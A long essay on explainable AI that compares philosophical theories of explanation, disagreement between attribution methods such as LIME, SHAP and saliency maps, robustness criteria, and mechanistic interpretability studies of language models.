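The derivation is the most controversial of the four. Schuster and Boge doubt that a network instantiates a law. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, points out that Hempel did not count a summary of particular facts as a law, and a description of a trained network is a long list of particular facts about its weights. Yet Páez also compares a model to a law of nature, because the model covers infinitely many possible inputs. Both observations seem right. A bank's lending rule applies to every possible applicant, and we can deduce a refusal from it, but it is a rule about one bank's software, not a law of nature.

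In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya accepts all four explanations but objects that Erasmus and colleagues left out unification. Erasmus and colleagues had argued that complexity never stops something from being an explanation, since a deduction with millions of premises is still a deduction. But complexity does matter on Kitcher's account of unification, because a good explanation derives many kinds of conclusion from few patterns of argument. Explaining the mammogram network's outputs requires a huge number of weights as premises, and all the conclusions are about breast tissue.

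A single pattern can cover the whole network and many others, but Kitcher also requires patterns to be strict, and this one excludes almost nothing. The nodes all work in much the same way, by adding up weighted inputs and applying a fixed function to the sum, and we fill in the weights as we fill in the masses of planets in Newtonian mechanics. As Räz notes, networks can in principle approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as we like, so with suitable weights the pattern would fit nearly any behaviour.

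### What the other counterparts explain

Salmon's account divides a population until no further division changes the probability of the outcome. Räz proved that such a division is equivalent to what statisticians call a minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary of the data that loses nothing relevant to the outcome. For the strep patients, this summary records whether they took penicillin and whether their strain resists it, and omits irrelevant details such as their names and heights.

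The information bottleneck generalises this idea by allowing some relevant information to be lost in return for a shorter summary. It looks for a summary T of the input X that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

Here Y is the correct output, I measures how much information one variable gives about another, and β sets the weight on keeping information about Y. According to the theory, networks implicitly solve this problem as they learn. Räz calls this explanation "general, mathematical, and subcausal".

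The scope of the information bottleneck theory is uncertain. Earlier researchers had reported that networks go through a compression phase during training. Saxe et al. (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, found that this depends mainly on the network's activation function. Functions that level off at both ends produce compression, but linear ones don't.

Symbolic regression can contribute to different kinds of explanation depending on how researchers use it. Suppose a network predicts the speed at which a dropped rock will land, and symbolic regression on its outputs returns the formula √(2gd). The network might work differently, for example by storing something like a long table of heights and speeds. The formula would then explain the network only functionally, by describing what it can do. If researchers found the formula in the network's inner layers, they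 would have evidence that the network had discovered the law. They could also explain the rock's speed itself by deriving it from the formula, however the network worked.

### Many methods, many kinds

Boge and Mosig conclude that, generally, several XAI methods can serve one kind of explanation and one method can serve several kinds. Their case studies support the first claim, since researchers used heatmaps in the cancer case and Shapley values in the caffeine case to identify possible causes. Boge and Mosig say less about the second claim, suggesting only that a saliency map might help with a mechanism or with the discovery of a law.

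The bank's rule, which requires a score (income minus twice yearly debt payments) of at least 20,000, provides a clearer example. Suppose the average applicant earns 40,000 euros and pays 5,000 towards debts, which gives an average score of 30,000. The refused applicant earns 35,000, pays 9,000 and scores 17,000. If income and debt payments are statistically independent, her Shapley values are

income: 35,000 − 40,000 = −5,000

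debt: −2 × (9,000 − 5,000) = −8,000

Together they make up the 13,000 points between her score and the average. She could take them as a hint that her debts were the main cause of the refusal, and test this by asking the bank to rerun the model with payments of 5,000. The model would then approve her. An auditor could instead collect the Shapley values of many applicants, notice that every extra euro of debt payments lowers the score by two, work out the rule and derive each refusal from it. The same method would have contributed to both a causal explanation and a derivation.

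A list of kinds also leaves out which part of machine learning someone wants to explain and which parts they use to explain it. Räz classifies explanations by both. A saliency map uses a trained model to explain one output, while the information bottleneck uses the model and its training procedure to explain the function it has learned. The refused applicant may have no interest in the training procedure itself but still need to hear about it if it explains her refusal.

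Grouping methods by technique doesn't solve the problem either. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods that work backwards from a network's output to its input and produce saliency maps. The simplest calculates gradients, on the assumption that these are the explanation. Grad-CAM's developers justified it by how well it locates objects in images. Layer-wise relevance propagation defines an explanation as contributions that add up to roughly the output, and its developers justified it mostly by how the saliency maps looked. Integrated gradients explain an input only by comparison with a reference input.

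Mattioli and colleagues assign the four methods to different philosophical paradigms, from logical positivism to postmodernism. These labels seem strained. A reference input, for example, serves much the same purpose as a contrast class, and using one doesn't require a commitment to postmodernism. But the comparison shows that closely related techniques can involve different assumptions about what an explanation is.

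### Does variety in science carry over to AI?

Räz argues that matching a method to a philosophical theory of explanation would not show that the method explains well, because philosophers have not agreed on a theory. Deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow fits Hempel's theory perfectly but is still a bad explanation of the height. A derivation of a mammogram's grade could also fit the theory and be a bad explanation of the grade.

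Räz also denies that the variety of explanations in science implies a similar variety in machine learning, since the two are different. Even if sand ripples have two good explanations, a model's output might have only one. Pluralists therefore need evidence from AI itself. Räz finds some in the way people's requests vary: they ask about different parts of machine learning, have different contrasts in mind, differ in expertise, and ask more or less general questions. He hopes there is a limited set of reasonable requests, each with a limited set of acceptable answers, but nobody has identified these sets yet.

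Schuster and Boge adopt what they call "a strongly pluralist stance", citing the variety of XAI explanations and Bokulich's work. They hold that different phenomena have different types of explanation, and that people can explain many phenomena with different techniques, one of which may be preferable in a given context. They do not say that people can explain every phenomenon with different techniques or that every technique gives a correct explanation, and they propose separate tests of robustness.

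Their statement also moves from types of explanation to techniques. LIME and Shapley values are different techniques, but both divide an output among features. If both correctly explained the same refusal, that would fit the statement, but it wouldn't show that the refusal has two kinds of explanation.

A complete description of an AI model implies every truth about how its outputs depend on its inputs, whereas neither of the two ripple models implies the other. A monist could therefore regard correct local explanations of an AI model as extracts from one complete explanation. This is convincing for the bank's formula, but nobody can take in a large network's millions of weights, so people have to choose between extracts. Pluralism about explanations of a model's outputs therefore depends more on the limits of human understanding than pluralism about ripples does.

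### Yao's four kinds of explanation

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, proposes a rival pluralism with new kinds of explanation, arranged along two axes. One axis runs from a model's mechanisms to its social setting, and the other from particular cases to general patterns.

| | Mechanistic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| **Particular** | *Diagnostic*: saliency maps, LIME, Shapley values | *Explication*: interface design, contrastive "what-if" tools |
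| **General** | *Expectation*: interpretable models, robustness, removing bias from data | *Role*: human involvement in decisions, risk mitigation, regulation |

Yao assigns each method to a cell according to the intervention it supports. People who want to change a model's output need to intervene on that particular trained model, so they need a diagnostic explanation. Those who want broad guarantees should intervene on the architecture. People can make an output easier to understand by changing how they present it, and they can make a model fit its social role by adding human reviewers or rules for its use.

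The scheme draws on Woodward's theory that causes are things we could manipulate to change their effects. All four kinds of explanation are supposed to identify such causes, so a monist about what makes something explanatory could accept them. Yao is a pluralist only about the purposes of explanation.

No cell can replace another, but some depend on others. For example, explication depends on accurate diagnostics, because an explanation that people find easy to understand also has to match what the model did.

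The chart lists each method only once, but some methods seem to belong in two cells. A refused applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation which changes would have altered the model's decision, so the explanation is diagnostic. It is also contrastive, and Yao counts a contrastive presentation as a way of making outputs understandable. The definitions allow one method to belong to both kinds. We would then judge the explanation by whether it is true of the model and, separately, by whether the applicant understands it. The taxonomy therefore works better for classifying what people use methods for than for classifying the methods themselves.

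Some entries also fit badly because they are ways of intervening rather than ways of learning where to intervene. Removing bias from data changes a model, and regulation restricts how people use it, but neither explains anything by itself.

### Are XAI outputs explanations at all?

Yao recommends calling many XAI methods "diagnostics" to avoid giving them too much authority. After a plane crash, the flight recorder gives investigators data, but a full explanation may also have to cover the crew, maintenance and regulations. Páez would go further and replace "explainable AI" with "understandable AI".

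Páez argues that a scientific explanation must be true, but that the simpler models some XAI methods substitute for the original model are always false. Rudin similarly argues that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be equivalent to that model, and nobody would need the original.

This is a good objection to anyone who presents a simplified model as an exact account. But an explanation can leave things out without being false. "An income of 38,000 euros would have been enough" omits nearly everything about the bank's model and is still exactly true. Science also relies on simplifications, such as Anderson's model of ripples, which treats sand grains as identical. Páez accepts that simplified models can provide understanding if they are "true enough", so the dispute is partly about which word to use.

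Páez also argues that nobody can verify the weights that produced an output, because many sets of weights predict about equally well. This is a problem for an outsider who has only the training data and the outputs, but developers can read the weights from the model's files.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan objects that the causes of an output are not reasons for it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute illustrates her point with someone who is asked why they gave an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. But something can explain a decision without justifying it. The bank's rule explains why the bank refused the applicant, even if it had no good reason to count debts twice.

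Erasmus and colleagues, replying to earlier work by Páez, distinguish explaining from understanding. In their view, a complete list of a network's weights explains the grade it gives a mammogram, even if nobody can understand the list. Networks therefore still count as explainable, but a patient who asked for an explanation would gain little from the list.

Boge and Mosig concede more to the critics, since they argue that an XAI output usually only helps people construct an explanation. This also makes the many-to-many relation between kinds of explanation and XAI methods less surprising. A thermometer reading is not an explanation by itself, but a doctor can use it to explain why a patient is confused, and a chemist can use it to derive the pressure of a gas.

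### Which pairings remain excluded?

Although the relation is many-to-many, some methods cannot provide some kinds of explanation. The information bottleneck cannot explain why one mammogram received a particular grade, because it is a theory of how networks learn. Removing information from a network's training data, as the particle physicists did, cannot reveal the network's mechanism. A formula fitted only to the network's outputs cannot reveal it either, because different mechanisms can compute the same function.

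Kästner and Crook (2024) make a related complaint in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They argue that the divide-and-conquer strategy used in much of XAI does not show how trained systems work as a whole, which people need to know to make the systems safe.

Other pairings fail only if someone relies on the method's output alone. The Shapley values for caffeine do not establish a cause by themselves, but an experiment on the compounds could establish one. The information bottleneck, by contrast, could not explain a single mammogram's grade even with further experiments.

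## When two methods disagree about the same prediction, is one of them wrong?

Two methods can explain the same prediction differently and both be correct, even when the model is trivial. Suppose a model takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. We want to explain this output by comparing it with a baseline where both inputs are 0 and the output is therefore 0.

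If we switch the features on one at a time, the first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. If we instead start from the actual input and remove one feature by setting it to 0, the output stays at 1, so by that measure neither feature matters. The nearest counterfactual changes both features, because no smaller change alters the output.

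Now suppose the rule is "output 1 if a and b are both 1". The first feature we switch on adds nothing and the second adds 1, so the Shapley values are again 1/2 and 1/2. This time removing either feature changes the output to 0.

| | "a or b" | "a and b" |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of a and b | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Output after removing one feature | 1 | 0 |
| Nearest counterfactual | Change both features | Change either feature |

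All of these answers are correct. Shapley values divide the credit for the output between the features, removal shows what one feature does while the other stays in place, and the counterfactual gives the smallest change that would have changed the output. Under the "or" rule, someone who took a Shapley value of 1/2 to mean that removing the feature would change the output would be misreading a correctly calculated value.

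Shapley values also depend on the baseline, and they do distinguish the two rules if we compare the output with its average instead. Suppose each feature is 1 half of the time, independently of the other. For "or", the average output is 3/4, and the expected output rises to 1 once we know that one feature is 1, so each Shapley value is 1/8. For "and", the expected output rises from 1/4 to 1/2 once we know that one feature is 1, and to 1 once we know that both are, so each Shapley value is 3/8.

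*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements between methods to choices of this sort. It concludes that we can learn about the model from a disagreement only to the extent that the methods share these choices. That seems too strong. If two features each have a Shapley value of 1/2, but removing either one alone has no effect, we can infer that each can substitute for the other. We can learn this from the difference between the two results because we know what each method measures.

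### How much do methods disagree in practice?

Research on disagreement began partly with a dispute about attention weights, which determine how much a language model draws on each word when processing a text. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued that these weights do not explain a model's output, partly because they correlated poorly with other measures of each word's importance. The argument assumes that good explanations agree with one another.

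Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested whether established explanation methods agree. They trained two kinds of language model on five datasets, two for judging whether a film review is positive and three for judging how a pair of sentences or questions is related. For 500 test items from each dataset, they ranked the words by importance using LIME, integrated gradients, a related method called DeepLIFT, and two approximations of Shapley values. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

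The average τ between methods was only 0.27. It was 0.43 for the simpler model, a BiLSTM, and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer, the type of network that later became standard. A τ of 0.11 means that two methods agreed on the order of roughly 55% of word pairs, compared with about 50% for random rankings.

Neely and colleagues argued that a ranking captures only a narrow part of what a model does, so many rankings may be equally faithful. They did not conclude that most of the methods were bad. In a film review, a few strongly positive or negative words may determine the model's prediction, and there may be no fact about which of the remaining words ranks thirtieth. However, the two approximations of Shapley values had an average τ of only 0.28 with each other. If both are meant to approximate the same values, at least one of them does it badly.

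In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all of them expected the numbers to differ, since LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are not on the same scale. They counted two explanations as disagreeing if the top features, their order, or their signs differed.

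The researchers then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For the news articles, two methods usually gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. For photographs, the results depended on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation between LIME and an approximation of Shapley values was 0.90 when they ranked whole regions of an image. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input, was 0.001 when they ranked single pixels.

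In the results for defendants, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input. But plain gradients and SmoothGrad both disagreed strongly with integrated gradients. We should expect this if the methods measure two different things. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a feature, while the other two measure how much the feature's actual value contributes.

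Two methods can give the same feature opposite signs without conflicting. Consider the bank whose model scores applicants by income minus twice their debt payments. LIME, applied to the score, gives income a coefficient of +1, because a higher income raises the score. The Shapley value of the refused applicant's income is −5,000, because she earns 5,000 euros less than average. Both are correct, and she could use both. One of the data scientists described two explanations of a refused loan, one with bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and the other with it counting against, and called this "a clear disagreement". It may have been, but we can't tell from the signs alone.

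Krishna and colleagues suggest instead that complex models make it harder for methods to find "the true explanation", so each method produces a different false one. They found that disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. However, plain gradients and integrated gradients also disagreed strongly about logistic regression, where both are easy to calculate accurately, so approximation errors probably don't explain all of the disagreement.

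Practitioners have no good way of telling these cases apart. When the researchers showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons participants gave for their choices concerned a method's general merits, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a poor reason if the model might be at fault. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, 12 either used personal rules of thumb or did not say how they resolved them.

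*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) later proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This may produce models that are easier to explain, but because it changes the model, we cannot use it to determine which explanation of the original was right.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) still finds disagreement between LIME and SHAP on models of credit risk. Eight features appear in both methods' lists of the ten most important, but the rank correlation (τ) for the order of those eight is only 0.43, which could easily be chance with so few features. LIME's most important feature, owning a home, is eleventh according to SHAP. A bank that used both methods would have some support for its list of important features but not for their order.

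Some disagreement is just noise. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept a classifier fixed and replaced exact ages in the data with age ranges. The SHAP values for age changed by more than their random variation in all six conditions. LIME's did so in only two, partly because they were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's when Patel repeated the same calculation. Pluralism can't justify this inconsistency, because if a method produces two substantially different results for the same question about the same prediction, at least one is inaccurate.

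### What do the impossibility theorems show?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on what we can learn from feature attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is **complete** if the contributions it assigns add up to the difference between the output and its baseline. It is **linear** if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

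Suppose someone uses such a method to find out which of two ways a model behaves near a particular input, for example whether the output rises or falls as income increases. Call the probability of correctly recognising one behaviour the sensitivity, and the probability of correctly recognising the other the specificity, in each case for the model that is hardest to judge. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

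A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so this is no better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood, and that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, such as ordinary neural networks.

Suppose a bank estimates the probability of repayment from income alone. The estimate is 0.8 for one applicant and 0.5 on average, so completeness requires her income to contribute 0.3. The contribution is 0.3 whether the model's estimate is rising, falling or flat near her income, so she cannot tell from it whether earning a little more would raise her estimate.

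This result is about the worst case, and the methods might do better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used explanations of 20 test examples per network to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

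This shows that people often draw conclusions that Shapley values don't support, not that the values were miscalculated. In one study of clinical trials, for example, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. That doesn't follow, because in the single-feature case, an applicant whose estimate equals the average has a Shapley value of zero however steeply the estimate changes with income.

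Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, by varying the feature and observing the output. This answers the right question, but it can take many queries. They calculate that for ten features, such as ten pixels in a watermark, it would take about 20,000 queries to have a 90% chance of detecting a small effect, even assuming the output never changes very abruptly.

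*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different result, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose a bank's records list each applicant's income before and after tax. One model may rely on the figure before tax and another on the figure after tax, with almost identical predictions. A faithful ranking puts a different figure first for each model. A stable ranking must not depend on which of these equally good models the bank trained, and a complete one must put one figure above the other, so a ranking that is both stable and complete is unfaithful to one of the models.

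The conflict is between two models, so it does not stop us from ranking the features correctly for one of them. But it is a problem for people who want to use the ranking to draw conclusions about the world. They would do better to treat the two figures as tied.

### Maps that ignore the model

Most of the disagreements so far arise because the methods answer different questions, but some methods fail whatever question we take them to answer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, gradually destroying everything it had learned. If a map explains how the trained network recognises a bird, it should change as the weights are replaced.

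Plain gradients and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed as the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map of the bird however many layers were random. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the training data, and they did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit.

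The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. A bird's outline is a plausible explanation of the label "bird", so people who judge maps by eye will easily be fooled. The integrated gradients map kept the bird's outline after randomisation, but the correlation between the original and new signed values fell to about zero almost at once.

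Later researchers qualified these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the gradients unmodified produce different maps when the network's weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the images and the task. It used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, highlighting whichever object the network had learned to identify and producing different maps for a random network.

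Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, infers that a failed test does not show that a method is insensitive to a network's weights in general. For some combinations of method, network and task, the network's structure is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. This is a fair correction, but the original maps of the bird still could not explain what the network had learned, because they were almost the same whether or not it had learned anything.

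### Two criteria for robust explanations

We usually have no independent record of the correct explanation to compare a method's output with. Schuster and Boge propose looking for robustness instead, as scientists do when they measure something with several instruments prone to different errors. Their proposal has two criteria.

**Explanatory robustness** is agreement between methods. Let z be an input together with the model's output for it, and let X(z) and X̂(z) be the explanations of z that two methods produce. Then the criterion requires that

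d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε

Here φ translates the second explanation into the form of the first, for instance by turning Shapley values into a heatmap. The distance between them is d, and ε is the largest difference we will tolerate. The methods must also give different explanations of clearly different cases, since otherwise they could agree just by always producing the same picture.

**Explanation method robustness** applies to a single method and has two parts. With d′ for the distance between two cases, they are

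if d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) < ε, then d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) < δ

if d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > ε′, then d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) > δ′

The first line requires similar cases to receive similar explanations (stability), and the second requires clearly different cases to receive different ones (sensitivity). Both requirements also have versions for comparing whole models. Schuster and Boge regard the randomisation tests as showing that most saliency maps are not sensitive enough to the model.

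Schuster and Boge's demand for agreement is compatible with their pluralism because it applies only to methods with the same explanatory goal. Dividing credit and finding the smallest sufficient change are different goals, so the different answers about the "or" rule don't count against any of the methods. Two programs that both calculate Shapley values from the same baseline have the same goal, and if their results differ, something has gone wrong.

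It is hard to say when two methods have the same goal. Schuster and Boge give broad examples of goals, such as explaining an individual decision, and cite the disagreement between LIME and SHAP as a failure of robustness. Yet LIME's coefficients and Shapley values can differ even in sign and both be right. But if two methods share a goal only when they calculate exactly the same quantity, their agreement shows little more than that the software works.

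The translation φ suggests that we can make the condition more precise by expecting two methods to agree only when the results of one can be translated into the results of the other. For the bank's score, multiplying each LIME coefficient by the difference between the applicant's figure and the average gives −5,000 for income and −8,000 for debt, which are exactly her Shapley values. The two methods agree after translation, so it makes sense to use one to check the other. For the "or" and "and" rules, no translation could turn the Shapley values into the effects of removing a feature, because the two rules have the same Shapley values but different effects.

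The criterion for single methods has a different problem, which appears in the model 2a + b. Its gradient is (2, 1) at every input, since raising a by one always adds 2 and raising b by one always adds 1. The inputs (1, 1) and (100, 50) are far apart, and so are their outputs, 3 and 250, so under the sensitivity requirement their explanations must differ. Shapley values with a baseline of zero meet this requirement, since they are (2, 1) and (200, 50). The gradient fails it by giving both inputs the same explanation, even though both methods are right about this model.

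Schuster and Boge anticipate that different cases may sometimes deserve the same explanation. They offer a weaker version, in which similar explanations of clearly different cases only have to be improbable:

Pr[d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) < Δ | d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > ε′] < λ

This doesn't help with 2a + b, where the probability is 1. But they also let λ vary, so that researchers can mark out regions where they know explanations should agree. For 2a + b, the region would have to include every input. The requirement would then test nothing, and we would need to know the model was linear before making the exception.

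Stability has exceptions too, but Schuster and Boge do not allow for them. Consider a model whose output is the larger of a and b. The gradient is (1, 0) at (1.01, 1), where only a affects the output, and (0, 1) at (1, 1.01), where only b does. The two inputs are almost identical and give the same output, but their correct gradients are completely different. A method that gave similar gradients for both would be more stable but less faithful.

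Robustness is not enough for correctness either, as Schuster and Boge recognise. An edge detector produces similar outlines for similar photographs and different outlines for different ones, and two good edge detectors would agree with each other. Only a comparison between models would show that their outlines don't depend on the model, which makes this comparison the most useful of the tests. The linear model's gradient passes it, because changing 2a + b to a + 2b changes the gradient from (2, 1) to (1, 2). But a correct explanation can fail it, since the "or" and "and" rules are different models with the same correct Shapley values at one input. It seems best to treat a failure of robustness as a reason to investigate, not as proof that an explanation is wrong.

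### Would simpler models solve the problem?

All the answers about the "or" rule are easy to check because the rule is so short. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare we should use models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules. XAI methods might still disagree about such a model, but nobody would have to rely on them.

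Simple models are often as accurate as complex ones, at least for data in tables. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older comparison in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. According to *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), many different algorithms predict reoffending about equally well. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, a neural network and logistic regression both had an accuracy of 84% on the data on defendants. For loan applicants, the network's accuracy was 70% and logistic regression's was 74%. Much of the disagreement they measured was therefore about networks that logistic regression could have replaced with no loss of accuracy.

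Räz agrees that we should prefer an interpretable model if it predicts equally well, but he has reservations when it doesn't. Rudin objects to XAI methods because their simplified explanations misrepresent the model. But a less accurate model misrepresents the phenomenon it is supposed to capture. Replacing an accurate opaque model with a less accurate transparent one may therefore avoid false statements about the model but lead to more false predictions about patients or borrowers.

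How much this matters depends on the task. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy improved for years as models became more complex. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists ten unsolved technical challenges for interpretable models, including making the internal parts of neural networks correspond to separate concepts. The proposal is therefore most convincing for decisions like the bank's, which depend on a few meaningful quantities.

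Even there, more than one explanation is possible. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the same explanation method to different types of model that make the same predictions, and finds that the models can rely on different features. Two banks could refuse the same applicant using equally accurate lists of rules, one based on her income and the other on her employment history. Each bank could explain its own decision completely and correctly.

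## Does looking inside a neural network give a single explanation?

Most of the methods compared so far describe how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, and several such descriptions can be true at once. Looking inside the model may not give a single explanation either. Developers can record every number it calculates on the way to an answer, but nobody can take in the full record. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore have to pick out the parts that matter, and there may be more than one good way to do this.

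### How researchers build a mechanistic explanation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data.

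The researchers first looked for meaningful parts. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million internal features, only a few of which are active at any time. They labelled these features by reading the texts that activate them, and found some for Dallas, some for Texas and some for capitals.

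Next, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, and discarded the weak connections. In the resulting diagram, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut that bypasses Texas operates alongside this route, so the two hypotheses were compatible.

Because the diagram describes the imitation, the researchers then checked the diagram against the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

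The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried. They write that even in those cases it captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Six months after August

Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, can say which month comes six months after August. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Earlier work had shown that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so one might have expected the model to move six places round the circle instead.

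They first located the calculation by copying parts of the network's internal state from one question to another. For example, copying the part that represents October in "six months after October" over the part that represents April in "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". Such swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the neurons of layer 18, but the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points just after them, which suggests that these neurons combine the month with the number.

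The researchers copied the model's internal result for "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer "February". They also copied the result for "six months after August" into ordinary sums. In over 60% of these tests, the model gave the expected number (here 14) or that number plus 100, and it never named a month. The circle of months appeared at the relevant point in the network only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

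The model represents a number by its position on several circles, each of which gives the remainder after division by a different number. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how it solves a separate small sum on each circle. For 6 + 8, the results include

0 (mod 2), 4 (mod 5), 4 (mod 10), 14 (mod 20)

The circle for 10 cannot distinguish 14 from 4, but the circle for 20 can.

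Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, account for most of what that layer's neurons contribute to addition. When Feucht and colleagues set these 28 to zero, the model's accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead set all the other neurons in the layer to zero, accuracy was still 86%. Both tests left the rest of the network intact, so they don't show that the 28 neurons produce the whole answer.

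The account also leaves out how the model turns 14 into February, a step the model often gets wrong. For questions it answered wrongly, it had still computed the correct sum in 63% of tests (for example, 30 for "twenty months after October"). To change the answer by altering the circles directly, the researchers had to make the signals ten times as strong as normal, which suggests that other parts of the network also contribute.

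Even so, the experiments helped distinguish between two explanations that fit the correct answers equally well. The network could reach "February" by moving round a circle of months or by adding numbers, and the internal evidence favours addition.

### How many explanations pass the same tests?

Ruling out one rival explanation can still leave others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how many could remain, using networks small enough for the researchers to list the candidates. One network, with two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output, computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical steps produce this rule, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

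The researchers first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right output with everything else removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They then listed every reading of each circuit that treated its neurons as logical steps and was consistent with the neurons' activity. There were about 536 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out each algorithm's steps. A match was perfect if changing the neurons always affected the output just as changing the corresponding step would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

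When the researchers widened each layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Networks that had to learn several logical rules at once allowed fewer explanations, but adding rules beyond four did not reduce the number significantly further.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different places. So we can't dismiss their result by saying that the explanations describe different levels of the network. But such explanations don't always contradict each other. Two circuits may each be able to compute the rule on its own, and there is a contradiction only if someone claims that each is *the* circuit the network uses.

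Different readings of a single neuron may also conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, so that its activity is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "a or b" if we count any activity above 0 as "yes", and "a and b" if we count only 2 as "yes". What later neurons do with the sum may rule out one reading, but the most accurate description is that the neuron adds. Some of the plurality therefore comes from insisting on describing what neurons do as logical steps.

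The two algorithms are harder to reconcile, because both passed a test that involved intervening on the network. Either the network carries out both, or the test is too weak to show which one it carries out.

### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers have found something similar in language models, not just toy networks. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a common test in which GPT-2, an early language model, completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. They searched for one set of connections that could do this alone, then for another that overlapped with it as little as possible. The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the network, and shared only 96. Both gave the right name every time. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every set.

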